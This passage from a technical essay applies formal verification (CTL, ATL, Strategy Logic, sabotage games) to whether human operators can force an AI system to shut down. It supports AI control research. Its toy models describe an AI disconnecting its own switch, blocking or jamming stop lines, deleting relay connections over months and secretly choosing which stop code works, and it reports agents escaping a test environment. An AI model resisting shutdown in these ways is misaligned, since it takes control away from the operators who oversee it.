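An existential formula can become false when behaviour is deleted and true when behaviour is added. The second effect is a problem even when nobody is hostile, because models often contain behaviour that the real system lacks.

An over-approximation is a model that contains every real behaviour and possibly some unreal ones. An under-approximation contains only real behaviour, but perhaps not all of it. Wei, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) write in *On the Consistency, Expressiveness, and Precision of Partial Modeling Formalisms* that over-approximations are sound for universal properties, such as the absence of errors, and under-approximations for existential ones. If an over-approximate world model has no path on which the machine restarts itself, the real machine has none either. But a path to "stopped" in that model may be one of the unreal ones, so it doesn't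 prove that the real machine can be stopped.

For example, suppose the real machine is the cut-off shutdown model, where the AI can disconnect its own switch. The engineer records only whether a signal is on the line, whether one has arrived and whether the machine has stopped. "Run" and "cut" both look like a running machine with no signal under way, so the engineer merges them into one state called "running". The merged state keeps every arrow into or out of either original state. It has an arrow to "sent" because "run" did, and the AI's move from "received" to "cut" becomes an arrow from "received" to "running".

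The result has the same graph as the base model. It contains every path of the real machine, but AG EF stopped is true in the model and false of the machine, because the model still lets the operator press stop after the AI has disconnected the switch. In the real machine, the operator can do nothing at that point.

An under-approximation would not help, because it might omit "cut". The AG in AG EF stopped requires the model to include every state the machine can reach, and the EF requires every path to "stopped" in the model to exist in the machine.

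### Plans with impossible branches

CaMeLoT, the tool by Nikolaou and colleagues that checks an agent's plan before the agent acts, deliberately over-approximates the plan's behavior by ignoring the conditions in loops and if-statements. A loop becomes a free choice between another round and leaving, and an if-statement becomes a free choice between its two branches. This keeps the model finite however many rounds the real loop takes, but the tool may block some safe plans. For example, a plan with a loop can fail AF(done) unless the check assumes fairness, because the model includes a path that repeats the loop forever.

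When enforcing a security policy, blocking a safe plan is usually a tolerable mistake. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven policies for an agent in a security operations centre, all of them universal. One requires the agent to request human approval before it isolates a computer. If no path in the model violates this policy, no path in the plan does either.

CaMeLoT can also extract requirements from the user's own request, using ten templates, and two of these contain EF. In one example, the user asks the agent to look through some bank transactions and to change the password if anything looks suspicious. The tool turns this into a formula:

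AG(call_get_most_recent_transactions → EF(call_update_password))

The formula means that once the agent has fetched the transactions, changing the password remains possible. Linear-time logic could not express this, so the paper's remark that linear time would have been enough for its examples does not apply here. If the plan changes the password only when a single payment is both above and below $100, the model omits the condition but keeps the branch. The formula is therefore true of the model, even though the plan can never change the password.

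Six of the 20 controlled cases in the paper's final experiment used the two templates with EF, and the tool blocked the bad plan in all six. The tool can easily catch a plan that leaves out the call, since the model then has no path to it. A plan that makes the call only under an impossible condition is harder to catch, because the model still includes a path to the call even though that path can't actually occur.

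The same thing could happen with a stop instruction. A plan that works through a list of files might read the operator's stop flag once, at the start, and test that saved value before each file. If the flag was off at the start, the operator can no longer interrupt the work, because the plan never reads the flag again. A programmer could easily make this mistake. A model that omits the branch conditions still has a branch to "halt" before every file, so a check that halting always remains possible would return "true".

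### Transitions that must exist

The remedy is to use two kinds of arrow, one for transitions that must exist and one for transitions that may. Larsen and Thomsen (1988) introduced such models, called modal transition systems, in *A modal process logic*. *20 Years of Modal and Mixed Specifications* (Antonik, Huth and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a measuring device that must be able to poll its sensor and report the value when it receives a request, and may also write to a log. An implementation has to include everything required and may add only what is allowed.

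Godefroid, Huth and Jagadeesan (2001), in *Abstraction-based Model Checking using Modal Transition Systems*, apply this to models that merge several real states into one. Let A and B be two merged states:

- There is a may-transition from A to B if at least one real state in A has an arrow to a real state in B.
- There is a must-transition from A to B if every real state in A has an arrow to a real state in B.

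A checker then uses may-transitions for claims about every path and must-transitions for claims about some path. To prove AG EF p, it follows may-transitions to find every state the system might reach, then looks for a route from each one to p made entirely of must-transitions. To refute AG EF p, it looks for a route of must-transitions to a state from which even may-transitions cannot reach p. If it can do neither, the answer is "unknown".

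In the merged version of the cut-off model, every arrow is a must-transition except the one from "running" to "sent", which is only a may-transition because "cut" has no such arrow. The checker can't prove AG EF stopped because "running" has no route of must-transitions to "stopped", and it can't refute the formula because every state has a route of may-transitions there. It correctly returns "unknown", since the merged model lacks the information needed to decide. If the engineer also records whether the switch is connected, "run" and "cut" become separate states and the answer changes to "false".

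The same check returns "unknown" for the file-processing plan. The branch to "halt" is a may-transition but not a must-transition, because it isn't available when the saved flag is off. The "unknown" result gives the engineer a reason to look at how the plan reads the flag.

Godefroid and his co-authors show that building and checking such a model takes no more computation than an ordinary over-approximation does. In his tutorial *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification*, Godefroid explains that a three-valued check reduces to two ordinary checks, one pessimistic about the missing details and one optimistic.

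### Choices and missing details

An AI's choice and a missing detail both give the model an arrow that a real run may never follow. Godefroid (2003) argues in *Reasoning about Abstract Open Systems with Generalized Module Checking* that a model must nevertheless represent the two differently. The paper uses may-transitions for the environment's choices and a third truth value, "unknown", for lost details.

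Godefroid's example program starts with x = 1 and y = 0 and reads a number from its environment. If the number is zero, the program sets x to 2f(x) and y to f(y), where f is a function the model doesn't specify, and then resets x to 1 and y to 0. The specification requires that y is odd at some point and that x is odd whenever y is. After an input of zero, x is even. If f makes y odd, the second requirement fails, and if f makes y even, the first one fails. An environment that sends zero therefore breaks the specification whatever f is, and generalized module checking returns "false". A method that treats the input as just another unknown detail would return "unknown".

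Suppose an engineer doesn't know whether the line in the base model is reliable. AG EF stopped still fails when the AI can delete branches, because the AI can defer whether or not the line works. If the check didn't separate the AI's choice from the missing facts about the line, it would return "unknown", and the engineer might waste time testing cables.

Godefroid's framework requires the engineer to know who controls each transition, and offers no safe approximation when this is unclear. For AG EF stopped, a simple workaround is to assign any doubtful state to the AI. The backward search then adds that state only if all its arrows lead into the set, instead of just one, so the change can turn "true" into "false" but never the reverse. A "true" result is still reliable, but a "false" one might be due only to the cautious assignment.

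How the engineer should treat a move that might not be possible depends on who would make it. The model should include every move the AI might have, such as disconnecting the switch, since an extra AI move can only make the check harder to pass. A move the operator might have should count when the checker works out which states the system can reach, but not as part of a route to shutdown. For example, if the operator might not have a key to the cabinet with the circuit breaker, the check should not rely on the breaker.

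## Naming who must be able to force shutdown

Module checking changes the test but keeps the formula, so the operator still doesn't appear in AG EF stopped. With alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), an engineer can name the operator in the formula by replacing "some path" with "the operator has a strategy", or make the same claim about any other group of agents.

### Turning the model into a game

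Alur and colleagues interpret ATL over game structures, which record who makes each choice. A game structure has four parts:

- a finite set of states, with the basic facts that are true in each
- a finite set of players
- for each player at each state, at least one available move
- a transition function, which gives the next state once every player has picked a move

A game is turn-based if, at each state, at most one player has more than one move. The shutdown model is turn-based. In CTL, its "Who chooses" column was only a note for human readers, but it is now part of the model, so swapping two of its entries produces a different game.

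A strategy for a player is a rule that gives the player's next move for every finite history of states. Suppose that each member of a coalition C picks a strategy. The outcomes from a state s are then all the paths from s that can occur when the members follow their strategies and everyone else moves as they like. ATL's strategic quantifier has this truth condition:

The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F p is true at a state s if the members of C have strategies such that every outcome from s reaches a state where p is true.

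E and A are the two extreme cases of ⟨⟨C⟩⟩. If C contains every player, their strategies determine every move and leave a single outcome. Together they can pick any path in the model, so ⟨⟨all players⟩⟩ means the same as E. If C is empty, nobody is following a strategy and every path is an outcome, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ means the same as A.

In the shutdown model, EF stopped is therefore equivalent to ⟨⟨operator, network, AI⟩⟩F stopped. The second formula shows explicitly that the agents trying to shut the AI down include the AI itself.

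A strategy may depend on the whole history, but Alur and colleagues note that for goals of the form F p in a finite game, strategies based only on the current state are enough. So if the operator can force a shutdown at all, they can do it by following a list that gives one move for each state.

### Collaborative and adversarial possibility

Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference with the cache-coherence protocol for Gigamax, which coordinates several processors that share memory. Engineers had verified the protocol with the CTL model checker SMV. One requirement was the absence of deadlock, meaning that no processor is ever permanently blocked from a memory cell. For a processor a, they wrote it in CTL as

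AG(EF read ∧ EF write).

This formula is true if the processors can always cooperate so that a eventually reads and eventually writes. It would be true of a protocol in which the other processors could lock a out for good, as long as they also had the option of letting it in. Alur and colleagues call this "collaborative possibility". Their ATL version is

AG(⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write),

which they call "adversarial possibility". It guarantees a its access to memory whatever the other processors do.

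Adversarial possibility may be stricter than necessary for processors, since one team usually designs them all and a fair scheduler might be enough to give each its turn. It seems a better fit for an AI that might resist. The formula doesn't rely on the AI's help, but it doesn't assume that the AI is hostile either.

### Which coalitions can stop the machine?

In a turn-based game, the backward search from module checking also finds the states where ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F p is true, if the members of C are treated as the system and the outsiders as the environment. The search adds a state where a member moves if at least one arrow from it leads into the set found so far, and a state where an outsider moves only if all arrows from it do.

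In the interlock model, when the coalition is the operator and the network, the search starts with "stopped" and adds "received", whose only arrow leads to "stopped". It then adds "sent", because the network can deliver, and "run", because the operator can press. If we remove the network from the coalition, the search gets no further than "received", because "sent" now belongs to an outsider and has an arrow back to "run", which isn't in the set.

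With three choosers there are eight coalitions. The table shows which of them can force a shutdown from "run".

| Coalition | Base | Interlock | Wired |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | no | no | no |
| operator | no | no | yes |
| network | no | no | no |
| AI | no | no | no |
| operator, network | no | yes | yes |
| operator, AI | no | no | yes |
| network, AI | no | no | no |
| operator, network, AI | yes | yes | yes |

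CTL can express only the top row (AF stopped) and the bottom row (EF stopped). The three models differ only in the rows between, so CTL's quantifiers could not distinguish them at "run".

In the base model, forcing shutdown takes everybody. In the interlock model, it takes only the operator and the network, and in the wired model, the operator can do it alone. No coalition can force shutdown without the operator, because an operator outside the coalition could wait at "run" forever. Adding a member never weakens a coalition, because the new member can still do anything it could have done as an outsider.

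Putting AG in front of the formula doesn't change the table. In the cut-off model, however, it would make every row "no", because even all three choosers together can't get the system out of "cut".

Labelling the steps of a witness path by hand gave the same three lists of names as the search, but the search is more reliable. It finds a circuit breaker that the operator can reach alone, even when a shorter path runs through the AI, and it leaves the AI out of the coalition when all the AI's moves lead to "stopped".

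The search also detects changes in who controls the relay. If the AI administers the server that carries the stop signal, the smallest successful coalition in the interlock model becomes the operator and the AI, even though the graph is unchanged.

### The formula for the operator

The requirement that AG EF stopped seemed to express is

AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped.

Of the four models, only the wired one gives the operator, at every reachable state, a strategy that leads to "stopped" whatever the network and the AI do. An engineer who trusts the line in the interlock model can add the network to the coalition, or keep the operator as its only member and add a fairness constraint on the network, as in Fair ATL. Adding the network to the coalition is the stronger assumption, because the network then delivers the signal whenever the strategy requires it, whereas a fair network may drop many signals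 before delivering one.

The new formula, AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped, also corrects the two weaknesses of AG(sent → AF stopped). The earlier formula remained true when somebody deleted the "press" arrow, and when the AI rather than the operator controlled "run". The new formula is false in both cases.

It does have a gap of its own, since a machine that always switches itself off after a minute satisfies it. The operator "can" stop that machine by doing nothing. To rule this out we can borrow from the train example of Alur and colleagues, where one formula states that the controller can make sure a grant happens and can also make sure it never does. For shutdown, the corresponding formula is

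AG(run → (⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped ∧ ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G ¬stopped)).

Whenever the system is at "run", the operator can force a shutdown and can also keep the system running forever. The condition "run →" is needed because, in the wired model, nobody can recall the signal once the operator has pressed. The wired model satisfies this formula too, but the machine that switches itself off does not. Together the two formulas express that stopping is the operator's decision, which neither EF nor AF expresses.

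### What the official wordings imply

Policy documents describe the same requirement in ordinary language, so the reader has to work out which quantifier they imply.

An international meeting on AI safety research, held in Singapore in May 2026, produced a consensus. A companion report on AI agents includes interruptibility among its ten principles. Under this principle, "human operators can" safely pause, stop or redirect an agent and undo what it has done "at any point", and the agent cannot interfere with the controls.

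"At any point" corresponds to AG, and "human operators can" corresponds to ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩, so the part about stopping literally means AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped. The interlock does not satisfy this formula because its line is unreliable.

The condition about tampering is weaker. It may mean that the AI alone must not be able to keep the system running against everyone else's efforts. Turn-based games of this kind are determined, so either a coalition can force its goal or the players outside it can prevent that goal forever. "The AI cannot prevent shutdown" is therefore equivalent to "the operator and the network together can force it", and the interlock passes. On a narrower reading, the condition forbids only moves like the one to "cut". The base model would then pass as well, because an AI that defers every request leaves the button intact. Meeting only this narrow condition would therefore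 give the operator very little.

The Singapore guidance is more specific about engineering, advising developers to build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges. In the shutdown model, this removes the AI's choice at "received" and turns the base model into the interlock.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to intervene in its operation or to interrupt it (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text of July 2026). They interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure "that allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state".

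The wording can be read as requiring either ⟨⟨overseers⟩⟩F(stopped ∧ safe) or only EF. The stronger reading seems better, because people who are "enabled to interrupt" a system have an ability, and the article's opening paragraph requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. But a procedure that "allows" the system to halt might only make halting possible, and the maker of the base model could say that its button does that. The text doesn't state whether the button has to work when the AI resists.

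The law professor Perez (2026) makes a similar complaint in *The Law of Stop*, finding that provisions like this one rarely settle who has the authority to stop a system and when, which states are safe, how to deal with resistance, and who answers for a failure to act in time. In ATL terms, those with the authority to stop the system are the coalition, and "resistance" concerns whether the AI belongs to it. Only seven of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed contain binding requirements about stopping.

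Two 2026 events that Perez describes show how much the coalition can vary. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The government relied on the company to comply. A few weeks later, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, which stopped the intrusion on its own without knowing where it came from. Hugging Face's ability to end the attack on its systems doesn't show that it could have shut down the agents.

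The law sometimes specifies a coalition. For certain biometric identification systems, Article 14 generally forbids the deployer to act on a match unless at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, so neither can authorize the action alone. A stop button usually needs to work for any one of several people. In ATL, the formula is ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩F stopped for two people who must act together, and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F stopped ∧ ⟨⟨b⟩⟩F stopped for two people who can each stop the system alone.

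Letting anyone stop a machine doesn't guarantee that someone will. Perez recounts a February 2026 accident at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell and got caught in an escalator. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and the man later died. A formula for "any one rider can stop the escalator" would have been true the whole time.

### Where module checking gives the same answer

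In turn-based games where everybody sees the current state, module checking AG EF p with the operator as the system and everyone else as the environment gives the same answer as checking AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F p. To prove this, let W be the set of states from which the operator can force p.

Suppose first that every reachable state is in W. Take any node of any tree that the environment can produce by deleting branches. The environment cannot delete the operator's branches, so from that node we can follow the operator's winning strategy when the operator moves. When someone else moves, at least one branch remains, and we can follow any remaining branch. The resulting path is an outcome of the winning strategy, so it reaches p. EF p is therefore true at every node of every such tree, so the model passes module checking.

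Now suppose that some reachable state s is outside W. The environment deletes nothing on the way to s. After that, the backward search tells it what to do:

1. At an operator's state outside W, every arrow leads to a state outside W. Otherwise the search would have added the state.
2. At anyone else's state outside W, at least one arrow leads to a state outside W, for the same reason. The environment keeps one such arrow and deletes the rest.

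No branch below s enters W. Every state where p is true belongs to W, so EF p is false at s and the model fails module checking.

The agreement doesn't extend to every formula. With the AI as the environment, the base model passes module checking for EX stopped ∨ EX run at "received", where X means "at the next state". The AI has to leave itself at least one move, so at least one half of the formula is true in each tree. But the ATL formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X stopped ∨ ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X run is false there, because the operator can't ensure either result. Module checking evaluates the two halves after the AI's deletions are fixed, whereas ATL requires one half to hold whatever the AI does.

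In general, neither module checking nor ATL can replace the other, according to *Module checking of pushdown multi-agent systems* (2020). Researchers had assumed for years that module checking was a special case of ATL (Bozzelli and Murano, 2017, *On the Complexity of ATL and ATL\* Module Checking*). A combined method, which tests an ATL formula against every way of deleting the environment's branches, is more expressive than both. Bozzelli and Murano show that it is EXPTIME-complete, so it is no harder in the worst case than module checking for CTL.

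For AG EF stopped, an engineer can choose whichever of the two repairs is more convenient. One advantage of the ATL formula is that a list of verified formulas shows whose ability the engineer checked. Another is that the engineer can test all eight coalitions on one model without redrawing the line between system and environment.

### Adding more components

AI systems usually change after their developers first model them, as when someone connects a new tool, replaces the model with a stronger one or adds a second agent. Alur and colleagues point out that ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p still holds after such additions, but EF p does not always. If a component a satisfies ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p on its own, then any larger system that contains a satisfies it too.

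To check a component on its own, we have to model its surroundings as an outsider that may do anything where the two interact. Connecting an actual component limits this behavior to what that component does, so some paths disappear. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p remains true, because it requires p to be reached on every path that a's strategy allows, and removing paths doesn't affect the rest. EF p requires only that some path reaches p, so it can become false if all such paths disappear.

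Suppose a manufacturer checks the interlock switch separately and treats the line as unknown. EF stopped is true because the line might deliver a stop request. A customer then connects the switch to a relay that never forwards stop requests, so no path leads to "stopped". If the manufacturer had proved that an operator standing at the switch can cut the power whatever arrives on the line, that proof would still hold with the customer's relay connected.

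The old proof applies only if the surroundings in the manufacturer's model include everything the new component can do at the connection. If an update gives the AI a password for the switch's controller, the AI has a move that the model lacked, and the proof no longer applies.

The same reasoning can make large models easier to check. *STV+AGR* (2022) describes a tool that splits a coalition's goal into one goal for each member, then checks each goal against a simplified version of that member's surroundings. The simplified version includes a counterpart of every path in the original. The tool is designed for players who cannot always tell states apart, a limitation that makes strategies harder to find.

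### When both sides move at once

A turn-based model can understate the operator's power to shut the AI down. Suppose the state "received" has an arrow back to itself, so the AI can stay there forever. The operator then never gets another turn, although a real operator could walk over to the circuit breaker while the AI did nothing. Game structures avoid this problem by letting several players move at the same time, but simultaneous moves create a new one.

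Suppose there are two stop lines, left and right. In each round, the operator sends a signal down one line while the AI blocks one. If the AI blocks the line the operator is using, they play another round. Otherwise, the signal arrives and the machine stops.

A deterministic strategy for the operator, such as "left, right, left, right", fails against an AI that blocks the same lines in the same order. Every deterministic strategy can be defeated this way, so ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped is false. But the AI has no winning strategy either, since any fixed blocking pattern fails against an operator who always uses the other line. The game is not determined, so "the AI cannot prevent shutdown" no longer implies that the operator can force it.

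The operator can solve the problem by tossing a coin. Each signal then gets through with probability 1/2, whatever the AI does. The chance that the machine is still running after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024, and the operator almost surely succeeds eventually. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) describes the same game with a snowball thrower who picks one of two windows to aim at and a target who picks one to stand behind.

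De Alfaro and colleagues distinguish three ways of being able to reach a goal:

| Grade | What the player can achieve | Time to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | the goal on every path | at most the number of states |
| Almost-sure | the goal with probability 1 | no fixed limit, but the average is finite |
| Limit-sure | the goal with probability as close to 1 as the player likes, though perhaps never exactly 1 | even the average may have no limit |

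With two lines and a coin, the operator succeeds almost surely, in two rounds on average. The limit-sure grade is easier to see if we adapt another of their snowball games. Suppose the AI can jam the stop line only once. If it jams the line just as the operator presses, the operator loses control for good. If it jams at any other time, the operator can press safely afterwards.

An operator who presses with probability 0.01 in each round succeeds with probability at least 0.99, because the AI has to guess the right round. But if the AI never jams, the operator waits 100 rounds on average before pressing. Raising the guarantee to 0.999 in this way raises the average wait to 1,000 rounds. In an emergency the operator might reasonably accept a lower chance of success for a shorter wait.

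ATL's quantifier tests only for the sure grade, so it returns "false" for the two stop lines, although many engineers would accept them. When players move at the same time and ATL returns "false", the almost-sure grade is therefore also worth checking. De Alfaro and colleagues give a quadratic-time algorithm for that check.

The coin helps only if the AI has to choose before it learns the result. If the AI controls a router that detects the incoming signal, it can always block the right line. Alur and colleagues give a small example of why this matters. A process changes the variable x while its environment changes the variable y. In one version the environment picks y independently, and in another it can base y on the new value of x. Both versions have the same paths, but only in the second can the environment keep x and y equal forever, so a complete list of paths is not enough here to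 show what each side can force.

Coin-tossing also becomes harder for a team. Suppose two operators must use the same line in the same round, and a mismatch locks them both out. If they share one coin that the AI can't see, they never mismatch and almost surely succeed. If each tosses a separate coin, they may lock themselves out in the first round. If they follow a fixed plan, the AI can block it. A good design would let a single operator send on both lines at once, since the AI can block only one.

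### An AI that cuts the lines

So far the AI has blocked signals without damaging anything. In a sabotage game, a runner moves through a network one connection at a time, trying to reach a goal, and after each step an opponent called the "demon" permanently deletes a connection of its choice. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (Gierasimczuk and Thoft, 2026) expresses such games in ATL*, an extension of ATL that allows more complicated goals. If the runner is a stop signal and the demon is an AI with control over the network, the game models an AI that removes its own stop channels.

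The coalition to name again depends on whether the demon wants to help or obstruct the runner. If it wants to help, the formula is ⟨⟨runner, demon⟩⟩F goal, which is equivalent to EF goal. If it wants to obstruct, the formula is ⟨⟨runner⟩⟩F goal. Gierasimczuk and Thoft prove that in a turn-based game with at most one connection from any point to another, the runner can force a win only if it starts at the goal or one step away. From any other start, the demon can wait until the runner is one step from the goal, delete that last connection, and do the same if the runner finds another way round.

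A stop signal that has to pass through even one relay therefore gives no guarantee against an AI of this kind, however many routes the network offers. But parallel lines between the same two points can help. In a chain of three steps, the AI can delete one line before the signal's second step and two in total before its third. The signal gets through if the second step has two parallel lines and the third has three.

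Counting lines on a network diagram can also underestimate how long the AI needs. Gierasimczuk and Thoft give an example in which a demon could cut a stationary runner off from the goal by deleting two connections. A moving runner escapes after the first deletion, and the demon then needs at least three rounds.

All of this assumes that the AI starts cutting lines only after the operator sends the shutdown signal. But AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped requires that the operator be able to force shutdown from every reachable state, including those where the AI has spent months deleting connections while the operator saw no reason to shut it down. By then the AI could have cut any finite number of spare lines, so the operator needs either a line that the AI cannot cut or somebody who repairs the damage.

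Gierasimczuk and Thoft also define a version with a builder, who adds a connection after each deletion. If the builder always restores the connection the demon has just deleted, the network is intact whenever the runner moves, so the runner can follow any route to the goal. The runner and builder can then guarantee reaching the goal as a coalition. The corresponding formula for shutdown is AG ⟨⟨operator, repairer⟩⟩F stopped, and it would be unwise to make the AI the repairer because the guarantee would then depend on its cooperation.

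### Cost and tools

Checking an ATL formula on a given model takes little more time than checking a CTL formula, because the time is still proportional to the formula's length times the number of transitions. Alur and colleagues show that ATL model checking is PTIME-complete, even for a fixed formula on turn-based games. CTL checking with a fixed formula needs very little memory. This is probably impossible for ATL, because ATL checking has to find routes that work whatever the agents outside the coalition do, while CTL checking only has to find routes through a graph.

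The number of transitions can itself be a problem when many players move at once, because each combination of moves is a separate transition. Ten players with two moves each produce 1,024 transitions from a single state. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (2008) shows that when the number of players isn't fixed, model checking ATL falls into complexity classes above NP that are unusual in model checking. Sabotage games also grow quickly, because each state has to record which connections are left.

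ATL* can express goals such as "if the network delivers infinitely often, the system stops", but it is much harder to check than ATL. Model checking for ATL* is complete for doubly exponential time. That growth comes from the size of the formula. For formulas of bounded size, the time is polynomial in the size of the model, so checking a short shutdown requirement might still be practical.

Alur and colleagues describe an ATL checker, part of the verification suite MOCHA, that represents large sets of states symbolically instead of listing them. *A Model Checker for Strategy Logic* (Čermák, 2014) extends another checker, MCMAS, to parts of Strategy Logic, a language that can also express game-theoretic ideas such as Nash equilibrium. The extended tool can produce a strategy as well as a verdict. An operator would find the strategy more useful than the word "true" because it specifies what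 to do at each state.

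## When having a strategy is not enough

A strategy that lists a move for every state is useful only if the operator knows which state the machine is in. Standard ATL assumes every player knows this. Its formulas also put no limit on how long a strategy takes or how complicated it is, so ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped can be true of a machine that no actual person could stop in time.

### Two codes that look the same

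Suppose the stop panel accepts two codes, A and B, and the AI secretly makes only one of them valid. The valid code stops the machine, and the other locks the panel permanently.

| State | Who chooses | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| start | AI | make A valid (to "A valid") or make B valid (to "B valid") |
| A valid | operator | enter A (to "stopped") or enter B (to "locked") |
| B valid | operator | enter B (to "stopped") or enter A (to "locked") |
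| stopped, locked | nobody | remain there forever |

The backward search for ATL starts with "stopped". It adds "A valid" and "B valid", because the operator has a winning move at each, and then "start", because both of the AI's moves lead into the set. So ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped is true at "start". The strategy is to enter A when A is valid and B when B is valid, but the panel looks the same in both cases. (With AG in front the formula would be false, but only because an operator who enters the wrong code ends up at "locked".)

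The usual remedy is to allow only uniform strategies, which make the same move in situations the player cannot tell apart. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) gives the definition for players who remember everything. Two histories h and h′ look the same to a player if they have the same length and the player cannot tell their states apart at any position. A strategy σ is uniform if σ(h) = σ(h′) for all such pairs. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F p is true at a state s if the members of C have uniform strategies such that every outcome from s reaches p.

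The histories "start, A valid" and "start, B valid" look the same to the operator, so an operator following a uniform strategy enters the same code after both. The AI can make the other code valid, so the formula is now false at "start".

The result depends on where the check begins. If the engineer's model starts at "A valid", after the AI has chosen, then "always enter A" is a uniform strategy that works, and the formula is true even though the operator would only be guessing. *Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, 2019) calls this the objective reading of ability. The subjective reading requires one strategy that works from every state the player cannot distinguish from the current one, so the formula is false at both "A valid" and "B valid". A shutdown requirement needs the subjective reading because the operator has to know which plan to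 follow.

Hidden information also makes memory valuable. Suppose a wrong code has no effect and the AI cannot change which code is valid. An operator who remembers the first attempt can always stop the machine by entering A and then B. An operator without memory has to enter the same code every time, since the panel always looks the same, and may never succeed. If the AI secretly picks again after each wrong entry, memory doesn't help. The operator then has to choose at random, which has a 50% chance of working on each attempt.

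An operator may be able to stop a machine but not know when to stop it. In *Module Checking for Uncertain Agents*, Jamroga and Murano describe a coffee machine with a reset button, whose customer cannot tell an error from a cup that is still waiting for milk. A customer who always resets after an error therefore also resets the machine when it is working normally, and never gets white coffee. Likewise, an operator who cannot distinguish dangerous states from harmless ones has no uniform strategy for stopping the machine only in the dangerous ones.

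### When no algorithm can do the check

No algorithm can decide every case for a coalition whose members see different things and remember everything they see. Alur and colleagues announced this result based on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis, and Dima and Ţiplea later proved it formally.

The proof takes any Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with an unlimited tape, and builds a three-player game in which ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok is true exactly when the machine never halts. Successive even levels of the game tree represent successive contents of the tape, with separate branches for separate cells. Some neighbouring branches look the same to player 1, and others look the same to player 2. Each player has to make the same move on branches that look alike to them, and this carries information from one cell to the next. To keep "ok" true, the two players must reproduce the machine's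 computation step by step. An algorithm for checking the formula would therefore decide whether any Turing machine halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

Many practical cases avoid this problem. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, list several in which the check is decidable:

- the players have no memory, or only a bounded amount
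- all members of the coalition have the same information
- the members form a hierarchy in which each one observes at least as much as those below, even if the order changes during play

A lone operator has the same information as the whole coalition, so the check for ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped is decidable. It can still take time exponential in the size of the model, because the checker may have to track every set of states the operator considers possible. The interlock needs both the operator and the network. If the network's staff can see everything on the operator's screen as well as their own, the two form a hierarchy. If each sees something hidden from the other and they cannot share it, the engineer has no general method for the check.

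### Who has to choose first?

A manufacturer could truthfully say of the two-code panel that whatever the AI does, there is a code that stops it. But that doesn't help the operator, who has to enter a code without knowing what the AI did.

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman (2007), in *Strategy Logic*, introduced a language with variables for strategies, which makes the difference visible. If x stands for the operator's strategy and y for the AI's, the two claims are:

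- ∃x ∀y (F stopped)(x, y): one operator strategy stops the machine against every AI strategy.
- ∀y ∃x (F stopped)(x, y): for every AI strategy, some operator strategy stops the machine.

The formula that begins with ∃x means the same as ATL's ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped, and it implies the formula that begins with ∀y. In a turn-based game with full information, the ∃x and ∀y formulas are equivalent because one side or the other always has a winning strategy.

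The ∀y ∃x and ∃x ∀y formulas differ when information is hidden or players move at the same time. Chatterjee and his co-authors defined their version of Strategy Logic for two players who take turns, and Mogavero, Murano and Vardi later extended it to many players who may move simultaneously. In the earlier game with two stop lines, the ∀y ∃x formula is true because some sequence of lines gets past any given blocking pattern, but the ∃x ∀y formula is false because no single sequence gets past them all.

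A shutdown plan fixed in advance needs ∃x ∀y, a single plan x that works against every AI strategy y, because the operator doesn't know what the AI will do and the AI may have read the plan. The weaker ∀y ∃x, which requires only that each AI strategy has some response that works, would be enough only if the operator could learn the AI's entire strategy before choosing a response. Drills can easily produce evidence for only the weaker formula, as when engineers review failed drills and find that a different response would have worked in each.

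Strategy variables also let an engineer require that one plan serve two purposes:

∃x (∀y₁ (F stopped)(x, y₁) ∧ ∃y₂ (F done)(x, y₂))

This formula is true if a single operator strategy stops the machine whatever the AI does and lets a cooperative AI finish its job. A plan to wait an hour and then press the button might qualify. Joining two ATL formulas with "and" would allow a different operator strategy for each half. Chatterjee and colleagues give a similar formula that uses one strategy twice and note that even ATL\* cannot express it.

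Another formula requires the operator to win only against opponents who guarantee some condition of their own. An engineer could use it to assume that the AI always keeps the stop panel connected, and then look for one operator strategy that beats every such AI. The assumption then appears in the formula, where a reviewer can question it.

### Promises and changes of mind

Suppose the company that runs the network promises to deliver every stop signal. In the interlock model, an engineer might write this as

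⟨⟨network⟩⟩G ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped,

meaning that the network has a strategy that always leaves the operator able to stop the machine. It seems that the formula should be true, because the network can deliver every time. In ATL it is false. When the checker reaches the inner part, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped, it discards the network's strategy and lets the network do anything again, including drop signals.

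*On Module Checking and Strategies* (Jamroga and Murano, 2014) discusses the same problem for an operating system that should always let a process print. One solution is to make strategies irrevocable. Once a player has chosen a strategy, the checker deletes every move the strategy doesn't use before it evaluates the rest of the formula. Here the checker deletes "drop", which turns the interlock into the wired model and makes the formula true.

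Irrevocable strategies suit a promise, but they don't suit the operator, who wants to keep the machine running while remaining able to stop it:

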